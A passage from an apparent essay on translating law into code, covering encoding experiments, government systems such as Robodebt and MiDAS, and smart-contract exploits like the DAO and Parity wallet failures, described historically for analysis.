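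These numbers are too small to show that lawyers make no difference. Even if adding a law student raised a team's chance of success from 11% to 40%, six mixed teams would produce no more than one correct tool about 23% of the time. The members of the successful mixed team also worked together unusually closely. Its law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the program's files fitted together, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

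### Making "undue hardship" computable

American courts use two tests for undue hardship. Most federal appeals courts follow the *Brunner* test, which asks whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan, whether the difficulty is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. The others use a more lenient test that considers the debtor's circumstances as a whole.

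None of the nine teams of programmers recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship, which left debtors to answer a question on which judges disagree. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, although it referred to employers. The last team left the exception out, so its tool treated every student debt as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy. Three teams found the *Brunner* test in their research but did not use it.

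All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five of their six teams resolved it by making the law harsher. Several replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 a year for a household of four, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more. Another team asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges have also allowed for small pleasures such as television or a pet. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

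The law students knew that judges had more discretion, but they wanted a boundary that a program could apply, so in effect they turned a standard into a rule. They didn't have to be harsh to do this, because they could have set an income limit well above the poverty line. Five teams working on one statute are too few to show that encoders generally prefer strict rules, but the pattern is worrying because it would harm people on low incomes.

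### Who would trust these tools?

After finishing, 16 of the 19 programmers and four of the six law students said they would put their tool on a website offering legal advice. Escher and colleagues then described an overloaded court in which clerks without legal training would record the tool's output as the official outcome. Fifteen programmers were still willing to offer their tools, but none of the law students were. One programmer wrote that computer science is meant to reduce people's workload.

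Two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners both refused to let their tools decide cases. One of them was on the mixed team that got the structure right. This is only a correlation in a tiny group, but it makes sense that people who learn more about a law become less confident that their code captures it.

The programmers in the speeding experiment were much warier. Robohub reports that all but one said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the other would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. They could easily imagine receiving the tickets, and 500 tickets in an hour is plainly absurd, whereas wrong advice about bankruptcy looks correct to anyone who doesn't know the law.

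### Three encodings of the Copyright Act

Legal training might prevent the more basic misreadings. In late 2020, Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act (*Encoding legislation*, 2023). All three had already worked on a project to turn legislation into code. They used Turnip, a language that combines defeasible logic with symbols for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions.

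In the first week, the coders worked separately for up to seven and a half hours, encoding exceptions that allow fair use of copyrighted work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they encoded sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. This time they first met for two hours to agree on the key terms, the named facts from which they would build their rules, and then worked separately again.

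Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two encodings as

similarity = number of shared items ÷ average number of items.

If one coder defines 50 terms, another defines 70, and they share 30, the similarity is 30 divided by the average of 60, or 50%. The researchers calculated it for terms and rules before and after a manual clean-up that standardised spelling and tense, removed words such as "the", and repaired some rules that would not run. The averages across the three pairs of coders were as follows:

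| | Week 1, no discussion | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The coders probably disagreed less than the zero suggests. The comparison used the text of the code, so two coders who meant the same thing but named it differently could score zero. They could also write equivalent rules in different forms, such as "if A or B, then C" in one version and "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" in the other. Since the clean-up alone raised the similarity of terms in the first week from about 4% to 40%, much of the original difference was probably in notation.

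The meeting seems to have helped, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much. Coders who start from a shared list of terms will share more terms. The rise in similarity between their cleaned-up rules, from 16.85% to 38.72%, is more informative because the coders still wrote the rules alone. But by then they were encoding new sections, which may have been easier. Witt and colleagues changed the sections so that the coders wouldn't become too familiar with the text, and they acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison between the weeks. A useful further test would be to run all three encodings on the same imaginary disputes and compare the answers, much as Escher and colleagues tested each bankruptcy tool on imaginary debtors.

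Some of the differences changed the legal meaning of the encoded provisions. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders encoded this as an obligation, and the third did not. One coder also combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. The researchers had told the coders to encode only the sections and leave out court decisions, so the task partly explains this mistake.

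The coders handled vague language more cautiously than most of the bankruptcy teams did. They often marked phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work" with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. That is a sensible way to encode a standard, much like the force majeure entry in the late-delivery program.

Agreement between coders also doesn't make an encoding correct, because all three could misread the statute in the same way. They couldn't ask a court to check their reading, since Australian federal courts rule only on actual disputes. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog commentary on the experiment, lists several limitations of the experiment, including the small number of participants, the non-standard measure of similarity and the lack of a definitive account of what the legislature intended.

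### Were these laws already in dispute?

A defender of encoding could object that the researchers chose unsuitable laws. Even judges disagree about undue hardship, and whether copying is fair depends heavily on the circumstances. On this view, programmers should encode only laws whose results are predictable, such as much of personal income tax, and leave the rest to people.

Escher and colleagues reply that most of their teams failed on a part of the statute that courts do not dispute. No court thinks a student loan cancels a debt from fraud, or that owing child support makes a student loan irrelevant. Nobody disputes the number on a speed limit sign either. Programmers can therefore encode even settled law incorrectly. They also have to recognise which parts of a law are settled, and none of the nine teams of programmers noticed that the meaning of "undue hardship" was unsettled.

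This reply is a convincing warning about how people encode law, but it does little to support the claim that purpose cannot be written down. The structure of the bankruptcy section is settled, so a tester can check it. A lawyer could have tried all eight combinations of the three types of debt in a few minutes. That kind of test would not work for undue hardship, because the lawyer would first have to know what a judge would decide about each debtor.

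### From students to official encoders

Thirteen of the 15 attempts failed, a rate of 87%. If the teams were a random sample of similar teams, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%, so even this small experiment is good evidence that inexperienced people working for a few hours usually get such a law wrong. We can't use it to estimate the error rate of a tax authority with specialist lawyers, professional testers and years to correct mistakes. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to projects with large budgets and long timelines. They think the conditions were closer to those of non-profit projects and legal hackathons, but they also note that government contractors often omit testing from their proposals to keep their bids low.

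The experiments are more useful for identifying the choices encoders face than for predicting how often they will choose badly. A professional team automating a speed limit would still have to decide how many offences to count in a minute of speeding. It would probably notice the question sooner than a student would, and could ask the legislature to answer it.

A team doing this work today could also use a language model, which might have prevented some of the bankruptcy mistakes. The rule that courts consider each debt separately and the *Brunner* test are both in ordinary legal sources, and GPT-5 worked out the governing rules from precedents in the car accident case. But if a model were asked only to encode the speed limit, its code might issue one ticket per reading, or one per trip, with no indication that there had been a choice. The team could reduce this risk by asking the model to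 list every point the statute leaves open, then giving the list to somebody with the authority to fill the gaps.

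## What government systems that apply law by code have shown

Governments already use programs to calculate taxes, pay benefits and count votes. Unlike the students in the encoding experiments, they can run the code on real cases for years and correct it. Much of this works well. In the worst failures, governments billed hundreds of thousands of people for money they did not owe, and programming mistakes explain only some of these failures.

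### A citizenship law in Prolog

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without a lawyer's help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how they used Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes rules and facts and the computer tries to prove the user's query from them.

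Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force. They are citizens if either parent was, at the time of the birth, a British citizen or settled in the country. Slightly simplified, the coded section is a conclusion followed by its conditions:

```
x is a citizen if:
    x was born in the UK on date d
    d is no earlier than 1 January 1983
    on date d, a parent of x was a citizen or settled here
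```

The computer works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether a boy called Peter is a citizen, it finds this rule and tries to establish each condition from another rule or by asking the user. When it asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" and see the rule that makes the father relevant. At the end, the user can ask for every step of the proof.

Later sections of the Act repeatedly forced the team to revise rules they had already written. For example, under one section a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so a man may legally become a father years after the birth. The program therefore had to record whether someone was a parent at a given time.

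The hardest provision treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, the computer cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so a straightforward encoding concludes that neither does and refuses citizenship to the child the section protects. The team saw that this defeated the Act's purpose and rewrote the rule so that the program could refuse citizenship only if both parents were known and neither qualified.

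The team left vague terms such as "good character" undefined, so the program gives qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Act lets a minister extend a twelve-month limit to six years, the program has one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the minister extends the limit.

This is good evidence that a program can reproduce the structure of a complicated statute. We can learn little from it about running a citizenship office, because Sergot and colleagues never intended to build a working system and tested the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. They also chose an unusually convenient law, which was largely self-contained and so new that no court had yet interpreted it.

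### A tax rule and its exception

Catala, the language for legislation that builds exceptions into its basic expressions, came out of a collaboration between programmers and tax lawyers. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, demonstrate it on section 121 of the American tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The exemption is normally limited to $250,000, but a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples who file a joint return. The central part looks roughly like this:

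```
definition limit equals $250,000

exception definition limit
    under condition joint_return and couple_qualifies
    consequence equals $500,000

exempt profit = the smaller of profit and limit
```

A couple qualifies if either spouse owned the home for long enough, both lived there for long enough, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years. If a couple who qualify make a profit of $420,000, all of it is exempt. If the husband had moved in only a year before the sale, they would not qualify, and under another paragraph their limit would be the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if unmarried. The wife's limit would be $250,000 and his would be zero, so they would owe tax on $170,000.

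If the programmer forgot the word "exception", the first couple would have two limits at once, and the program would report a conflict. Catala also has no built-in definition of a year, so the programmer has to specify how many days "two years" means. In this case, a regulation sets the number at 730. The code for each paragraph is directly below the text it translates, so that a lawyer can compare them.

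Comparing the code with the law is still difficult. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students with no programming experience part of the code, in which they had deliberately reversed one comparison sign. After a short question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of those seven had missed the error. The researchers found this "very encouraging" for a two-hour course. An American tax lawyer would probably have done better.

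### Where governments use coded law

Tax is probably the best established use. Merigoux, Monat and Gaie write in *Étude formelle de l’implémentation du code des impôts* that the French tax code defines a mathematical function for calculating a household's income tax, and that the tax authority implements this function in its own language, M. By 2021 the implementation had some 80,000 lines of M and ran on a system designed in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes Mlang, which translates the old code into modern languages. Mlang's developers checked it against the authority's private tests, and the authority was moving to it for real tax returns when the paper was written.

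The Dutch tax authority writes tax rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule states a result and the conditions for it. Diver reports in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the authority runs these rules both internally and on its website. *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age* (Chau and Livermore, 2024) gives a South Korean example of law as code in practice, in which researchers translated the Building Act into code for checking building permits.

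Rules as Code is more ambitious, because anyone's software could run the official version of the rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists work of this kind in New Zealand, Denmark and New South Wales, the French tax administration's use of Catala, and a pilot on GovCMS, the Australian government's platform for public websites.

New Zealand's Better Rules project put policy officials, legislative drafters and programmers in one team, so that writing the code would expose gaps in the draft law. The end product was still an ordinary statute. Denmark, by contrast, asks legislators to use simple rules and unambiguous terms wherever they can, so that agencies can automate more decisions. Diver worries that the Danish approach may lead ministers to neglect policies that are hard to code, including ones that depend on an official's discretion.

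OpenFisca is free software for coding tax and benefit rules. In 2021 the French government's public benefits simulator used it to estimate what people could claim. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) still lists it as a leading system, beside Catala and PolicyEngine-US, which covers several years of American tax law. Experts encode the rules for all three. Uses like these produce estimates or apply rules automatically, but they don't execute the rules with final effect.

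### Mistakes in translating the law

Merigoux and colleagues also coded the whole French family benefit, which takes up 27 articles of the Social Security Code, and compared their results with the official simulator's. The results matched, but when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it omitted an exception in a distant article, under which the income cap does not apply to one-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers then corrected the mistake. If the source code had been secret, the matching results would have looked like proof that the code was right.

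A similar mistake in New South Wales changed the result of a council election, according to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguity in Italian electoral law. The state's electronic counting system transfers votes between candidates, but the law did not make clear which transfer was the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same stage. The official specification explained the procedure in prose and in a sketch of the program, and the two contradicted each other. The certified software followed the defective reading.

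Even simple arithmetic can go badly wrong when a system has to do a lot of it. Merigoux and colleagues describe a French military payroll system that had to handle 174 kinds of bonus and supplement. Some families received a payment of three cents, while others learned years later that they supposedly owed the state enormous sums. The government eventually scrapped the system. In the United States, nearly a million people received the wrong pandemic relief payment or none because of errors at the tax authority.

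Programs can also apply the wrong year's law. A new statute often has transitional provisions that keep some people under the old rules for a time, and *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* finds that encodings of only the current text get these cases wrong. The paper also cites a test on 51,956 Chinese court judgments from around the introduction of the country's Civil Code, in which nine language models strongly favoured the newer law. Models that write code can make less visible mistakes too. When Wiles asked GPT-4, now an old model, to translate four legal statements into code, three of the resulting programs ran normally but contained the wrong rule, and two of them imposed a duty on the wrong people.

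Diver cites a report by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, which found that the online system for Britain's Universal Credit benefit was built on an interpretation of the law that differed from the legislation. Staff also could not override the system in some cases where fairness called for it, such as to accept a claim earlier than usual. The charity thought that better design could have avoided some of these problems.

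Part of the trouble is how agencies divide the work. In France, lawyers usually write a long specification in ordinary language, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute. They then spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it means. Lawsky (2023), in *Computational Law and Epistemic Trespassing*, recommends that a lawyer and a programmer write the code together at one screen. The bankruptcy experiment, though small, also supports this approach.

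Lawsky also points out that a machine built on a false assumption will usually fail, but people can keep acting on a false legal conclusion. Australia's government acted on one for about four years.

### Robodebt: unlawful policy in working code

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in unemployment and student benefits. The law set these payments fortnight by fortnight, so somebody who earned nothing in one fortnight could receive the full amount for it, even if they found a well-paid job later in the year. People owed a debt only if the government had actually overpaid them.

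The scheme started from the annual pay that employers reported to the tax office. The program spread that pay evenly over the fortnights in the employer's record, which often covered the whole year, and compared the average with what the person had declared. If the figures didn't match, the person received a letter asking for an explanation. Anyone who never saw the letter, or could not find payslips from years earlier, could receive a bill calculated from the average.

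A simplified benefit shows what went wrong. Suppose it pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims $500 for each. She then stops claiming and earns $1,600 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual pay is $20,800, or $800 a fortnight on average. Somebody who really earned $800 would be entitled to

500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = $150.

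The program would therefore treat her as overpaid by $350 in each of the 13 fortnights and send her a bill for $4,550, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same wage all year, but it fails for those with casual or seasonal work, which many people on benefits do.

Robodebt's code did what the government had asked, so more careful programming would not have helped. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2023 the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Blycha and colleagues cite the commission's report as documenting a case in which automated decisions did harm at scale without adequate legal control.

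The scheme also removed people from the process. Staff who investigated such mismatches could previously ask employers for pay records, but now the recipient had to disprove the debt.

In 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid an additional A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

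Robodebt is weak evidence that code cannot capture a law's purpose, though it is often used as an argument against automating law. The statute's words were clear enough that a textualist and a purposive judge would both have rejected the income averaging. With fortnightly pay records, a short program could have applied the rule correctly.

### MiDAS: silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Under state law, fraud penalties applied only to people who had deliberately misled the agency, so somebody had to decide what a claimant had intended. Claimants also had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the state took their money.

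According to the claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS spread the pay an employer had reported for a three-month period evenly over the weeks. A person who had lost a job halfway through the period therefore seemed to be earning wages while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent multiple-choice questions, often to an online account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if no reply came within ten days.

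A person could owe a penalty of four times the benefits received, on top of repaying them. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that about 93% were wrong. In another group of cases, where staff had taken some part, about 44% were still wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff who mostly rely on the computer's output seem to be a weak safeguard. Altogether, the state wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million.

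Robodebt's central fault was an unlawful policy. Michigan's rule was lawful, but MiDAS encoded it badly by treating a mismatch in the records and an unanswered form as proof of what a claimant intended. Several teams in the bankruptcy experiment similarly replaced "undue hardship" with the poverty line. Removing the staff who would have looked at each accusation made MiDAS's error far more harmful. A clerk could have cleared many of the accused claimants by phoning their employers and asking for the date of the last shift.

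### Should official code be law?

A government that publishes code for a statute has to decide what happens when the two conflict. Suppose France had made the family benefit code official before anyone noticed the missing overseas exception, and a well-paid couple in Martinique with one child asked for the payment without the income cap. If the code were the law, they would lose. If it were evidence of what the law means, they would have to persuade a court that it was wrong, which they could do by pointing to the article. If it were only a tool, the court would apply the article and ignore the code.

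The argument for an official encoding is that everyone who writes software for a law now has to interpret it separately. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, promotes Rules as Code for this reason. A single correction to a published encoding could repair every program that relied on it. Diver describes a more extreme possibility, put forward by a writer named Wong, in which drafters treat the code as authoritative and the public reads a text generated from it.

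Diver argues that such encodings should never have legal effect. If the couple in Martinique won their case, the judge would write the decision in ordinary language, and an official would have to translate it into code. That official would be interpreting the court's interpretation, and the process would have no obvious end. People who could read the code would also know more about the law than people who could only read the text. And a court can read an old statute in light of new circumstances, while an outdated program keeps producing results.

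Agencies have to update their software after a court decision even if the code has no legal status, so the problem of translating judgments into code is less decisive than it looks. The couple can rely on the judgment at once if the text is the law, but they may have to wait for the programmer if the code is the law.

Hildebrandt, whom Lawsky quotes, gives the broader reason for caution that law is not "a bag of independent rules". The couple might also rely on the constitution or an earlier judgment, neither of which is in the family benefit code.

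Diver reports that Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes take a middle position, regarding an encoding as one interpretation of the law rather than a translation of it. The differing encodings in the copyright experiment support this view. But when an interpretation is built into a payment system, the person whose payment is missing experiences it as binding. Le Sueur wants to treat the software application as law and put it under democratic control, because it is what actually governs people's dealings with the state. Parliament could get most of that benefit by requiring agencies to publish and test their code, without making the code the final authority.

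Other proposals try to prevent disagreements by keeping text and code together. Catala puts them together on the page, and New Zealand's Better Rules brought them together during drafting. The approach is especially good at catching accidental ambiguity. For example, a notice that says "No entry unless you have a ticket" clearly keeps out people without tickets, but it doesn't make clear whether everyone with a ticket can enter. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts how the lawyer Layman Allen found this ambiguity of "unless" in an American patent statute. Allen also counted eight possible readings of one section on the sale of goods, although courts tended to adopt only one because other sections made the meaning clear.

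Drafting a rule in both English and code exposes the problem while the drafter can still fix the English. But vague words are often deliberate, as Ma and Wilson warn, so a drafting team should not treat "reasonable" as an error.

Blycha and colleagues want to extend the idea to AI agents. In their design, a "smart legal instrument" sets the limits of an agent's authority, and a computer checks those limits each time the agent acts. The instrument can include a clause incorporating the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. The design still needs testing, and somebody would have to decide what those court decisions require before a computer could check an action against them.

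For benefits and taxes, the most sensible arrangement is probably to publish the code, let courts overrule it, and let people rely on it when it errs in their favour. The government wrote the program and has the means to test it, so a family that trusted the official calculator should not have to repay money because a programmer overlooked an article of the law.

### What the successful systems share

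The coded rules that work best depend on arithmetic or on plain facts such as dates and places of birth. Their key terms already have settled definitions, often because someone resolved the awkward questions earlier, as the American regulation did for the length of a year. When a term has no settled definition, the better encodings leave it for a person to decide.

Even a system that does little more than arithmetic, as Robodebt did, can misapply the law if it lacks the facts the law requires. When the nationality program lacked a fact, it prompted the user for it. Robodebt and MiDAS instead used an average, which people then had to disprove. A benefits program that has only annual pay could stop and request the payslips.

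Outside checking also seems to matter. It found the error in OpenFisca, and the authority's own tests gave good reason to trust Mlang. These comparisons are not a fair experiment, because developers reported many of the successes themselves, and a wrong estimate from a simulator does less harm than a wrong debt. Still, each of these conditions would cost little to meet compared with refunding A$751 million.

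People affected by a coded decision also need an appeal they can use before the government takes their money. Michigan's claimants had a right to appeal, but it was of little use to those who never saw the accusation. In Australia, members of the appeals tribunal ruled from 2017 onwards that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the program, so the rulings helped only those who had appealed, while everyone else kept receiving bills for another two years.

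## What smart-contract exploits show

Unlike Robodebt, a smart contract that nobody can change offers no appeal, and anyone who finds a gap in it can anonymously take the money within minutes. An exploit is the use of a program for gain in a way that its code permits but its makers did not intend. Ten years of exploits are the largest test so far of execution that cannot be reversed, although the headline figures include many thefts in which the code was not at fault.

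### The DAO's withdrawal function

The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum. Members bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. It opened on 30 April 2016 and raised about $150 million in four weeks. Griff Green, who worked on it, recalls in a documentary that nobody had any training in auditing smart contracts, because there had been none to audit (Blockworks, *‘Code is law,’ revisited, in new feature doc*).

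The fund's website offered an English description for educational purposes only. If the description conflicted with the program, the program's execution was final: "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation".

Members who disagreed with the fund's decisions could leave with their share. The function that let them do so made its payment before it updated their balance. Reduced to its essentials, it looked like this:

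```
withdraw():
    amount = caller's balance
    pay amount to caller
    caller's balance = 0
```

On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can set off code in the contract that receives it. The attacker wrote a contract that responded to each payment by calling the withdrawal function again, before the previous call had reached its last line. Suppose the fund holds 100 ether, of which the attacker owns 10:

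| | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the fund | Ether paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First call pays | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second call pays | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Third call pays | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| All three calls finish | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The last line sets the balance to zero three times, but only after the money has gone. If the programmer had swapped the last two lines, the balance would have been zero by the second call, which would have paid nothing.

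On 17 June 2016 the attacker used this method to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, then worth more than $50 million. Developers had publicised this kind of bug the week before. On 12 June a co-founder of Slock.it, the company that wrote The DAO's code, had assured investors that no funds were at risk.

In Grimmelmann's terminology, the ordinary meaning of the function was that members could withdraw their share once, and its literal meaning was that they could withdraw it until the money ran out. Under the terms, the literal meaning seemed to control. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker but never authenticated, relied on that meaning. It called the repeated payments a feature and warned that a fork would seize "legitimate and rightful ether".

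### The fork and the case against it

The attacker could not spend the money at once. A member who left The DAO received their share in a new fund with the same rules, which locked it for about four weeks. Volunteers used the time to drain most of the remaining ether through the same bug so they could return it.

Developers first proposed that the network refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. They dropped the idea when researchers showed that an attacker could use the new rule to swamp the network with computation at no cost.

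Most users then adopted the hard fork. At block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, the new software applied a one-time rule that moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a contract whose only function was to pay token holders one ether for every 100 tokens. The fork deleted no blocks, so anybody can still read the record of the theft.

Supporters of the fork could argue that everyone knew what the function was for, and that it was absurd to let a thief keep $50 million because two lines were in the wrong order. The ether was still locked, so the fork took nothing from anyone who had received it innocently. The thief would also have owned more than 4% of all ether, and the network planned to let ether holders approve its blocks.

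Opponents replied that investors had accepted the code as final, and that many supporters of a rescue had money in the fund. They argued that if users could reverse one transaction, later victims would demand the same, and so might governments. Turnout was also low. The voters held only some 5% or 6% of all ether, and holders of about 87% of that share voted in favour.

The endless rescues that some feared have not happened on Ethereum itself. Blockworks describes the DAO fork as the network's only really contentious one, though the people running smaller chains have been more willing to intervene, as on Gnosis Chain after the Balancer theft. The objection about fairness has held up better. A court should apply the same law to a lost £100 as to a lost £100 million, but users will not rewrite a blockchain to recover £100. The DAO's investors got their money back partly because there were so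 many of them.

Crafa concludes from the fork that when large sums are at stake, nobody really accepts a security error as part of the contract they signed. That is true of most people, but not of investors like Ou or of the users who stayed on the old chain, Ethereum Classic, and left the stolen coins where the code had sent them. Crafa's other observation, that a blockchain does less to build trust into algorithms than to move it to the miners, programmers and companies that keep the system running, is harder to dispute.

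Ethereum Classic's community had refused on principle to reverse transactions, but it later could not stop attackers from reversing them for profit. A blockchain of its type accepts whichever version of its history has the most computing work behind it, and after most users had left, it took much less computing power to outdo the rest of the network. In January 2019 and again in August 2020, attackers produced longer versions of the chain's recent history and used them to spend the same coins twice.

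### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies published wallet software that paid out only when several owners approved. To save storage, each wallet kept its money in its own contract but ran instructions stored in one shared contract, called a library. In July 2017 a thief used an unprotected set-up function to take over three wallets and steal about $30 million. Parity then published a corrected library.

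The new library was a contract of the same kind, and nobody had run its set-up function to give it an owner. In August a contributor had recommended running it, but Parity had treated the suggestion as a convenience to add later. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the function, became the library's owner and triggered its self-destruct command, explaining, "I accidentally killed it."

The 587 wallets that depended on the library stopped working, with about 514,000 ether still in them. That ether was worth some $150 million at the time and nearly $1.2 billion at the price in late October 2026. The balances are publicly visible, and their ownership is undisputed.

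In April 2018 developers proposed a hard fork to restore the library. In an informal vote weighted by ether, 55% opposed it and 39% supported it, and Parity decided not to risk another split. The rescue would have been morally simpler than the DAO fork because it didn't involve taking ether back from a thief. But fewer people owned the frozen ether, and there was no deadline for recovering it. Some opponents also objected to bailing out a company whose software had already failed once.

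Parity's case is the clearest example of the harm final execution can do. A judge would have needed a few minutes to find that the owners should have their money. Fabian Vogelsteller, an Ethereum developer who appears in the documentary, explains that when a system has no owner, nobody can fix it if it breaks.

### Two arithmetic errors

A computer stores a whole number in a fixed amount of space. If a calculation produces a number too large to fit, some programs drop the leading digits and carry on, which is called an overflow. For example, a four-digit counter would show 6,000 plus 4,003 as 0003.

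Truebit, a project for checking computations, had a contract that sold tokens and bought them back. It calculated the purchase price by adding large numbers and dividing the result. In January 2026 an attacker ordered so many tokens that the sum overflowed, and the contract charged almost nothing for them. The attacker sold the tokens back at the proper price and repeated the process, taking about 8,500 ether, worth some $26 million.

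The flaw had been there since 2021. The latest version of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, already stopped any calculation that overflowed, but Truebit's programmers had used an older version without this protection.

Cetus, an exchange for digital tokens on the Sui blockchain, had both audits and an overflow check. The check compared a number with a limit before the program shifted it to the left, an operation like adding zeros to the end, but the limit was far too high. On 22 May 2025 an attacker chose a number that passed the check and still overflowed, so the program gave the attacker an enormous share of a trading pool for a single unit of a token. The attacker cashed in such shares for about $223 million. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the accounts that held about $162 million of it, and later voted to return that money.

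Several auditing firms had examined Cetus. The presence of the check was probably reassuring, and its incorrect limit was a single long constant in a supporting library. Balancer's mistake was also in the mathematics underlying the exchange.

### How much money goes missing, and how

The best-known annual totals count every large theft of digital currency, whatever its cause. The firm Chainalysis put losses at $3.38 billion in 2024 and $3.41 billion in 2025 up to early December, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). A narrower series from the security company Immunefi covers decentralised finance (DeFi, or financial services run by smart contracts). The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) gives Immunefi's figures. The first two totals in the table come from earlier Chainalysis reports.

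| Year | All thefts | Losses in DeFi |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $3.7 billion | $2.62 billion |
| 2023 | about $1.7 billion | |
| 2024 | $3.38 billion | $534 million |
| 2025 | $3.41 billion | $680 million |
| 2026, to late October | about $8.7 billion | |

The last total follows from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, which attributes $7.4 billion, or 85% of the year's losses, to North Korean hackers. Francis's *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (2026) gives almost the same total, $8.74 billion, but only $2.51 billion for 2025. The security firm CertiK counted about $9.2 billion by 31 October, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). CertiK's total is higher because it includes phishing, in which thieves trick people into handing over access.

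Differences of this size are normal. For the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) found loss estimates between $1.17 billion and $1.28 billion, based on 107 to 268 incidents. It warns against adding figures from different trackers. The yearly totals above are good enough to show that 2026 was by far the worst year, but not to measure small changes.

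Total losses from crypto hacks are a poor measure of flaws in code, because most of the money is lost in other ways. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counts 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, of which 125 were smart-contract exploits. Compromised keys, staff accounts and signing systems made up only about 15% of incidents but accounted for 76% of the $972 million lost. All other incidents cost about $233 million, including $24 million that robbers took by physical force. The 125 exploits therefore cost at most about $209 million, an average of no more than about $1.7 million each. A separate count by the firm Blockaid, reported by Unchained, attributes a similar share, 74%, to compromised keys and systems.

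Losses in DeFi were also far lower in 2025 than in 2022. Immunefi credits continuous checking, rewards for reporting bugs, and more researchers. It sells some of these services, but the downward trend is plausible. Its 2022 figure also probably includes large thefts of keys. Still, programmers seem to have become better at protecting smart contracts that hold a lot of money.

### Binance and the valid signature

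Nearly three-quarters of the 2026 total comes from one theft. On 29 October attackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Binance is a company that holds its customers' money, so the theft was more like a bank robbery than like the attack on The DAO. Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025), updated after the theft, states that "no smart contract was exploited."

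A digital wallet has a secret key, and the network carries out any instruction signed with that key. Binance's preliminary findings suggest that the attackers reached the signing system through an engineer's laptop, without stealing the key. Much of the money then left in ordinary signed payments.

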